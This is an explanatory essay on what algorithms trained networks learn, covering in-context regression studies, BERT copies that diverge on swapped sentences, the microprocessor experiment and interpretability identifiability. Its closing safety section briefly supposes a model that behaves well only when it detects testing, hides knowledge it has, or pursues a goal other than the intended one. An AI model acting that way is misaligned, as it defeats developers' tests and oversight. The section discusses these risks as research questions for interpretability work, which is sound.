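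Statisticians have several methods for this problem. Least squares finds the weight w that makes the sum of the squared errors smallest. With one weight, the formula is:

w = Σxy / Σx² = (1 × 3 + 2 × 6) / (1² + 2²) = 15/5 = 3

Ridge regression adds a penalty λ for large weights, so w = 15 / (5 + λ). If λ is 1, w is 2.5 and the prediction for an input of 4 is 10. Ridge regression is the better method when the data contain random errors and most true weights are near zero. If the errors have variance σ² and the true weights have variance τ², the ideal λ is σ²/τ².

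Gradient descent starts with a guess and repeatedly improves it. With a suitable step size, the next guess in our example is w + 0.1 × (15 − 5w). Starting from 0, this gives 1.5, 2.25, 2.63 and 2.81, so each step halves the error. Newton's method instead estimates 1/5 by repeatedly replacing its estimate m with 2m − 5m², then multiplies the result by 15 to get w. If m starts at 0.1, w goes from 1.5 to 2.25, 2.81 and 2.99. Each step squares the error as a fraction of the correct weight, so after one more step Newton's method is as close as gradient descent is after sixteen steps.

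Least squares and ridge regression are different functions because they give different predictions, though the predictions are close when the ridge penalty λ is small. Gradient descent and Newton's method are different algorithms that both compute least squares if they run for long enough. If gradient descent stops early, its weight is too small, so its predictions resemble those of ridge regression. An observer who sees only predictions could easily confuse these methods.

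*What learning algorithm is in-context learning?* (Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues, 2022) compared the predictions of trained transformers with those of the textbook methods. On data without random errors, a large transformer almost exactly matched least squares, even when it had seen fewer examples than there were weights to estimate. Many sets of weights then fitted the examples perfectly, and the transformer's predictions matched those of the set with the smallest weights. On data with random errors, it behaved like ridge regression with the ideal λ, and rational analysis would have predicted both results.

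Smaller networks behaved differently. One-layer networks most closely matched a single step of gradient descent, though the match wasn't good. Those with two to four layers most closely matched ridge regression, even though the data had no random errors, and those with eight or more most closely matched least squares. Predicting this would require knowing the network's size as well as its task.

Akyürek and colleagues placed these comparisons at Marr's computational level and said the comparisons did not settle which algorithm the transformer uses. To investigate the algorithm, they trained a second network, called a probe, to read certain quantities from the transformer's internal numbers. The probe recovered the combined products of inputs and outputs (the 15 in our example) about halfway through the transformer, and the estimated weights some layers later. This order makes sense, but gradient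 descent and ridge regression both use these quantities, so we can't tell from them which method the transformer follows.

*Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (Fu, Chen and colleagues, 2023) examines how quickly the predictions improve from one layer to the next. The researchers trained a separate output stage for each layer of a 12-layer transformer to see what the network would predict if it stopped there. From the third layer to about the ninth, each layer improved the prediction as much as three steps of Newton's method did. Gradient descent would have needed many more steps to match each layer's improvement than to match the previous layer's.

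Fu and colleagues then made the problem harder for gradient descent. Suppose the data determine one weight a hundred times as strongly as another. A step size small enough to be safe for the first weight may correct only 1% of the error in the second at each step, so gradient descent needs about 460 steps to reduce that error to 1% of its original size, while Newton's method needs nine. On data of this type, they found that gradient descent took 2,000 steps to reach the solution and Newton's method took 21. The transformer still did well, and it is hard to see how 12 layers could carry out 2,000 steps of gradient descent.

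This is good evidence against ordinary gradient descent, but it does not show that the network uses Newton's method. Fu and colleagues found that another fast method, BFGS, matches the layers in a similar way, and they claim only that the network does something of this general type. Other researchers later found a variant of gradient descent that can imitate Newton's method. Fu and colleagues also proved that a transformer can run one step of Newton's method per layer, but their trained network progressed three steps per layer, so it cannot be following that construction exactly. Ruling out ordinary gradient descent still leaves other procedures that fit, as in Anderson's argument about mimicry.

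### A hundred copies of one model

The difference between a slow and a fast method matters little on easy data, where both have time to finish. On hard data, a network limited to a few steps of gradient descent would give bad predictions, and a test made up of easy data would not have revealed this.

*BERTs of a feather do not generalize together* (McCoy, Min and Linzen, 2020) reports an example of this in language. The researchers trained 100 copies of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, to judge whether one sentence follows from another. All the copies started from the same version of BERT and learned from the same examples. They differed only in the order of those examples and in the random starting weights of the small part that produces the answer.

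On ordinary test questions, the copies all scored between 83.6% and 84.8%. The researchers then tested them on sentence pairs designed to detect a shortcut, which is to assume that one sentence implies another whenever they share all their words. The shortcut fails on "The doctor visited the lawyer", which does not imply "The lawyer visited the doctor". On pairs like this, with the subject and object swapped, accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%.

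The ordinary test could not reveal this because it contains few such sentences. If they make up 5 in every 1,000 questions, the scores of a copy that gets them all wrong and a copy that gets two-thirds right will differ by only a third of a percentage point. The training data also contained few such sentences, so training did little to favour one copy over the other. McCoy and colleagues suggested that there are many solutions that training is equally likely to reach, and that a network needs stronger built-in biases to reach the same one each time.

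BERT is small by today's standards, and we cannot infer from these results how much copies of a current model would vary. The copies also did not necessarily use a hundred different algorithms, since some may have relied on the same shortcut to different degrees. But a developer who trains one copy and gives it only the ordinary test cannot know whether it will get 0% or 66% on the swapped sentences.

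If a system will only ever receive inputs like those in the test, which algorithm it has learned may not matter. Its behaviour on other inputs depends on which of the equally good solutions it has learned. The test with swapped sentences shows that researchers can sometimes identify the solution from behaviour alone, but in that case they first had to suspect a particular shortcut.

### Whether looking inside settles the matter

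Anderson expected that a direct view of the mind's codes would end the dispute about mental images. Eric Jonas and Konrad Kording tested a similar expectation on a machine that engineers already understood. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?* (2017), they simulated an early games console's chip of about 3,500 transistors and recorded its activity while it ran three games, including Donkey Kong and Space Invaders. They then analysed the data as neuroscientists analyse brain recordings, without using what they knew about the chip's design.

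In one experiment, Jonas and Kording disabled the transistors one at a time. Some were necessary for only one of the three games. No transistor on the chip is specific to a game, however. A transistor may belong to a circuit that does one simple operation, such as part of an addition, and perhaps only one of the games depends on that operation. A similar result in a brain might have been reported as the discovery of Donkey Kong cells. Jonas and Kording concluded that their methods found interesting patterns in the data but did not explain how the chip processes information.

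The experiment shows that complete access to the parts is not enough if nobody knows what functions to look for. An engineer who knows that a processor must add numbers can search for a circuit that adds. However, the experiment tested fairly crude methods, and neural network researchers have better ones. They can change any internal value by an exact amount, run the network again on the same input, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts.

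Several algorithms may explain the same answers. For example, a network might answer 1 if exactly one of its two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. It could check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Or it could check whether only the first input is 1, then whether only the second is, and answer 1 if either is true. The two procedures calculate different intermediate results, so we might expect the network's internal values to show which one it uses.

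In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once: Is Mechanistic Interpretability Identifiable?*, Méloux, Maniu and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Some researchers first look for a circuit, a part of the network that can reproduce the behaviour by itself, and then interpret it. Méloux and colleagues found that several circuits could reproduce the behaviour, and that a single circuit could have several interpretations. Other researchers start with a possible algorithm and look for internal values that match its steps, checking the match by changing those values. With this approach, more than one algorithm matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

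These results come from tiny networks and simple logical functions. In a larger network doing a harder task, fewer explanations might fit, or the extra units might allow more. Méloux and colleagues suggest that we may not need a unique explanation if the one we have lets us predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for inputs like those already tested. But two explanations of the network's inner workings that fit those inputs equally well may make different predictions about new ones, as two copies of BERT can. Researchers would then have to find an input or an intervention for which the explanations predict different results.

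### Combining the levels

Several researchers have proposed studying neural networks at more than one of Marr's levels. In *The Cognitive Revolution in Interpretability*, Davies and Khakzar (2024) point out that every trained network's representations are its internal numbers and its algorithm is the calculation it performs on them, so saying this about a particular network is not very informative. They divide the work of explaining a network into semantic interpretation, which identifies what the internal numbers represent, and algorithmic interpretation, which identifies what the network does with them. The probes for regression weights are an example of semantic interpretation, and the layer-by-layer comparison with Newton's method is closer to algorithmic interpretation.

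Davies and Khakzar warn that a simple probe may miss information that the network stores in a complicated form, and that a powerful probe may learn to compute the answer itself. Akyürek and colleagues needed a fairly powerful probe, so they ran the same test on a transformer that had never needed to infer weights. The probe did much worse on that transformer, which suggests that the original transformer had computed the quantities itself.

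Ku and colleagues match each level with methods used to study people and animals. At the algorithmic level, these include asking a model which things are similar and analysing its systematic errors. For example, a system that processes several coloured shapes at once may mix up their colours, so such errors are a sign of parallel processing. These methods do not require access to the model's weights. At the implementation level, researchers can replace some of a network's internal values with those it computes for another input and see what changes.

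Researchers agree less about where to start. Van Bree describes programmes in neuroscience that begin with the task, with the physical parts, or with rival algorithms that researchers then test against recordings. The study by Fu and colleagues resembles the third kind, because it began with known methods and compared them with the transformer's layers. Van Bree also insists that a circuit is not the brain's mechanism if it produces the right behaviour with a different algorithm. By that standard, a textbook method that matches a transformer's predictions is only a candidate for the algorithm the transformer uses.

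The levels are most useful when each makes up for a weakness in another. In the language example, an analysis of the training data can show that a word-matching shortcut would score nearly as well as real understanding. Researchers then have reason to test sentences with the subject and object swapped. If a copy of the network fails, they can look for the part that compares the words in the two sentences, disable it, and see whether the mistakes stop. Any of these steps can disprove the proposed explanation.

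### Questions that safety tests leave open

For AI safety, the most important inputs are often ones that nobody can include in a test. Suppose a model refuses all of 10,000 dangerous requests. If these were a random sample of the dangerous requests it will receive, we can be about 95% confident that it would comply with fewer than 3 in 10,000. But the model could get this perfect score whether it learned to refuse dangerous requests in general or only those worded like the ones in tests, and this estimate doesn't apply to requests worded in other ways.

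Good behaviour in tests also doesn't show whether a model has the goal its developers intended or another that led to the same actions, as with the agent that ran to the end of the level instead of to the coin. A model might also behave well only when there are signs that it is being tested. Tests without those signs would help, but the developers may not know what the signs are. A model that fails to answer a question about making a weapon may not know the answer, or may know it and not give it. Davies and Khakzar mention monitoring such hidden knowledge and abilities as one use of interpretability for safety.

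An inner explanation can help with these questions if it yields predictions that the tests do not. If researchers think a model refuses because it detects danger, they can reduce the internal values that seem to represent danger without changing the request's wording. The refusals should then stop. They can also increase those values during a harmless request, which the model should then refuse. If the model still answers, the explanation is wrong or incomplete, however well it fitted the 10,000 refusals.
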